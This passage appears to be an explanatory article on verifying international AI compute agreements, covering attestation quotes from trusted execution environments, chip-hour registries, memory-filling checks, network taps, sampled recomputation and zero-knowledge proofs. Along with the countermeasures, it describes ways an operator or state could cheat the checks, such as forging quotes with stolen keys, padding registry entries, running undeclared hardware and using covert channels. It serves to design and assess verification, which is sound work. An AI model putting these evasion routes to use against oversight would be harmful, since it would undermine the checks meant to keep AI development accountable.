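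The authority can reasonably use quotes to decide which sites its inspectors visit first. It should still choose some visits at random, because a buyer who has stolen a key will have the cleanest records.

For rival states, both kinds of distrust apply. Suppose the United States and China agree to check each other's data centres, and both use American processors. China can't rule out that the United States has obtained signing keys from the vendor, which would let an American data centre forge any quote. The United States can't rule out that Chinese engineers have extracted a key from a server in their own building. Scher and Thiergart warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and physical attacks published since then support that warning. Neither state should treat a quote as sufficient evidence by itself. The job claim is the weakest because,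 even when true, it doesn't rule out other jobs.

### What ran on the other chips

A quote covers one virtual machine. It contains nothing about a second virtual machine on the same server, the idle GPUs in the next rack or an undeclared building. Gloria Z calls the missing property completeness, meaning an upper limit on undeclared computing power.

That limit has to be tight. Take a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10¹⁵ operations per second, and suppose that 1% of its capacity escapes the declarations:

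10,000 × 1% = 100 GPUs

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The target of 10²⁴ operations is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Gloria Z wrote the post as a fellow there. The estimate assumes the GPUs run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, which is more realistic for training, the hidden run would take about 290 days. A looser threshold would give auditors more time. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models with systemic risk, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang. Even at full speed, the same 100 GPUs would need more than three years to reach that threshold.

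To rule out the hidden run, an auditor has to account for the chips' time. Over 100 days, 10,000 GPUs provide 24 million GPU-hours, and the missing 1% is 240,000 of them. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry in which the operator lists what each chip did, so the auditor can show that too few hours remain for a violation. An operator can cheat by padding the entries, such as by listing a 90-hour job as taking 100 hours. The auditor can catch this by rerunning some jobs and comparing how long they take with the listed times.

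Auditors can also check the registry against the site's power use and network traffic. The processor's own performance counters would give finer detail, but CounterSEVeillance showed that they can also reveal secret keys. In another check, auditors fill a machine's free memory with random data, then require the machine to return randomly chosen pieces of it by a deadline. A machine holding a second, undeclared model wouldn't have room for all the data. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a whole pod, a group of up to a few hundred AI chips, would take tens of minutes, and filling its built-in disks would take hours. The pod can't do its normal work during the check, so auditors could run it only occasionally.

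Another approach is to make hidden capacity less useful. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips exchange data quickly within groups of 128 while restricting each group's connection to everything else. That outside connection would carry enough data for a chat service's answers but not for gradients, the corrections that chips exchange while training a model together. Auditors would then have less reason to care what each group was doing.

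None of this would reveal an undeclared building. To find one, states would have to rely on satellite images and intelligence work, as Harack and colleagues suggest, along with whistleblowers and records of every chip from the factory onwards. Small sites matter too, because advances in distributed training may let several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each train one large model together.

### The case for commercial hardware

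People who work on verifying AI agreements disagree about whether rival states should use TEEs at all. Gloria Z would start from commercial confidential computing. Companies already sell private AI services that run in confidential virtual machines, and their customers' software checks the quotes. An auditor could make much the same checks on those machines without reading any user's data. Customers who want privacy would pay for most of the engineering, so governments wouldn't have to force companies to install something used only for a treaty.

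The objection is that a commercial product is designed to resist weaker adversaries than a treaty would face. Gloria Z concedes that such a product is built to stop a dishonest operator who cuts corners, while a treaty has to withstand a state with spies, influence over vendors and its own access to the data centre. A company gains little by defending against such a state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that a handful of firms own the designs, and that an international agreement can't depend on any one firm's supply chain.

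Gloria Z replies that researchers can fix most of the known weaknesses, and that a long list of discovered flaws doesn't show that the approach is broken. This is convincing for software but less so for memory encryption, where Intel says no update can fix the servers already in use. Gloria Z also offers no settled answer on who should hold the root keys.

### Open and jointly made chips

Gloria Z's long-term remedy is open hardware. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square develop security chips whose designs outsiders can study, and some commercial products, such as Chromebooks, already contain such chips. Cryptographic software and the Linux kernel became shared, public components because parties that distrusted one another all depended on them, and the same might happen with security chips.

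Even if a design is open, a particular chip may not match it, as with the altered dopants. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest that rival states make verification chips together. These chips could sit in the network equipment, outside the AI chip. They wouldn't need the most advanced manufacturing process, so the states could use older factories and watch every step.

According to Cankaya, arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This gives some reason for doubt, but the best answer is that a chip that only hashes network traffic can be extremely simple too.

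Harack and colleagues think devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused effort. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, including certification and installation across whole clusters, and longer if countries have to agree on an open design. The shorter estimate seems plausible for a prototype made from existing parts, but hard to believe for a new chip that two hostile governments have to approve.

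### Verification without a mutually trusted chip

Cankaya, who works at MIRI, argues that rival states should give up looking for a processor they can both trust. In his design, each side trusts only its own computers, and the two sides compare results:

1. Small devices called network taps hash all the traffic that enters or leaves a group of AI servers.
2. The verifier receives only the hashes. The operator (called the prover) keeps the data.
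3. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed set of computers inside its own data centre.
4. At least three separate systems, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the data against the hashes and rerun the work.
5. If all the systems agree, a short verdict leaves the sealed area.

The only parts both sides have to trust are simple enough to inspect, such as enclosures, one-way optical links and splitters made of fused glass fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier's devices send, so the operator can check that no secrets are leaving. Because the design doesn't depend on the hardware's signature, the operator couldn't fake the result with a stolen attestation key or a vendor's back door.

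It depends on guards and sensors instead, because a hidden cable or radio would bypass the taps. Cankaya thinks it practical to hold such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, smuggling out a 1 TB model would take about 250 years:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 1,000 bits per second = 8 × 10⁹ seconds

But a 100-byte answer would take less than a second, so someone could still use a hidden model to answer short questions. The sealed computers have a stricter requirement because they handle the operator's secrets, and leaking even a few bits could matter.

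The design is a working draft, and Cankaya lists many unsolved problems. Nobody has yet built a fixed-hardware version of the network filter it needs, and he hasn't settled how to install and power the taps securely. He also leaves open how the two sides would tell cheating from a malfunction. His best reply to sceptics is that no single layer has to be perfect, because a state cheating in secret has to escape every check every time.

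Between rival states, TEEs mostly lose any advantage they have in needing fewer guards. Harack and colleagues assume that inspectors will examine and continuously monitor the hardware whether the agreement uses confidential computing or network devices. Once the inspectors are there, Cankaya's taps give stronger evidence than a quote, because they don't require trust in a vendor. Quotes are still worth collecting as a second source. Harack and colleagues propose running both systems in parallel with separate roots of trust, so that a cheat would have to defeat both. The two wouldn't be fully independent, because both would send their evidence to the same neutral data centre, which the states would build and guard together.

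### Recomputing a sample

Rerunning every job would double the cost of computing, but a random sample is enough. If a fraction p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 1% of its records. To have the same chance of catching one who falsifies 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 checks. These numbers don't depend on the size of the data centre, so the verifier needs to check a smaller share of the records as the site grows.

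The rerun has to give exactly the same result, and ordinary GPU arithmetic makes this difficult. GPUs round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps two significant digits and has to add 10, 0.4 and 0.4. Starting with 10 and 0.4 gives 10.4, which rounds to 10, and adding the other 0.4 gives 10 again. Starting with the two small numbers gives 0.8, and adding 10 gives 10.8, which rounds to 11.

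Cankaya proposes that the operator record everything that affects the order: the GPU model, the software versions, the exact weights, how the work was divided among GPUs, and how many requests the machine processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment during normal use. He has shown with a small language model that software can then reproduce the GPU's arithmetic exactly, though his program isn't yet efficient.

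### What a zero-knowledge proof costs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation produced a certain result, and it reveals nothing about the private data involved. The verifier doesn't need to trust any chip or see the weights. The difficulty is the cost. ZKML, an early system for AI models, runs on ordinary processors, while the newer zkLLM uses GPUs. VeriLoRA proves steps of fine-tuning with LoRA adapters. Cankaya and Peigné - Lefebvre and colleagues give these figures:

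| What someone wants to prove | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|
| One run of a model with 81 million parameters (ZKML) | About an hour on 128 processor cores |
| One pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model (zkLLM) | 803 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| One fine-tuning step on a 13-billion-parameter model (VeriLoRA) | About 250 seconds on one A100 GPU |
| A complete training run, by the prevailing estimate | About 500,000 times the cost of training |

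The last figure would mean spending $50 trillion for a $100 million training run. A TDX quote takes about a second, whatever the size of the job.

Proving only a random sample of requests makes proofs practical for a chat service. At 803 seconds per proof, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. If the operator sets aside 100 of those GPUs, it can prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If none of those proofs fails, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules. A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 GPUs for the same assurance, if proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in zkLLM's tests.

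These systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for answers but not for training, where the verifier wants to know exactly which operations ran. They propose a design that proves the GPU's real arithmetic at randomly chosen steps. They estimate it would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a working version could be ready in about 36 months.

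Nobody has built the proposed design, and the proposal lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the part of training that works out how to change each weight, for models with a million parameters or more. According to the proposal, nobody has ever done this. It presumably means with real GPU arithmetic, since VeriLoRA and others have done it with whole numbers. Failure would force a redesign. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of their weights for each token), although both are increasingly important in leading systems.

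Even this design needs independent physical evidence that a training run took place, because an operator could otherwise invent a consistent set of numbers for a run that never happened and prove statements about them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, like Cankaya, therefore want auditors to install their own network taps at the data centre. A proof also covers only the work the operator submits, so, like a quote, it gives no information about a GPU the operator has left out.
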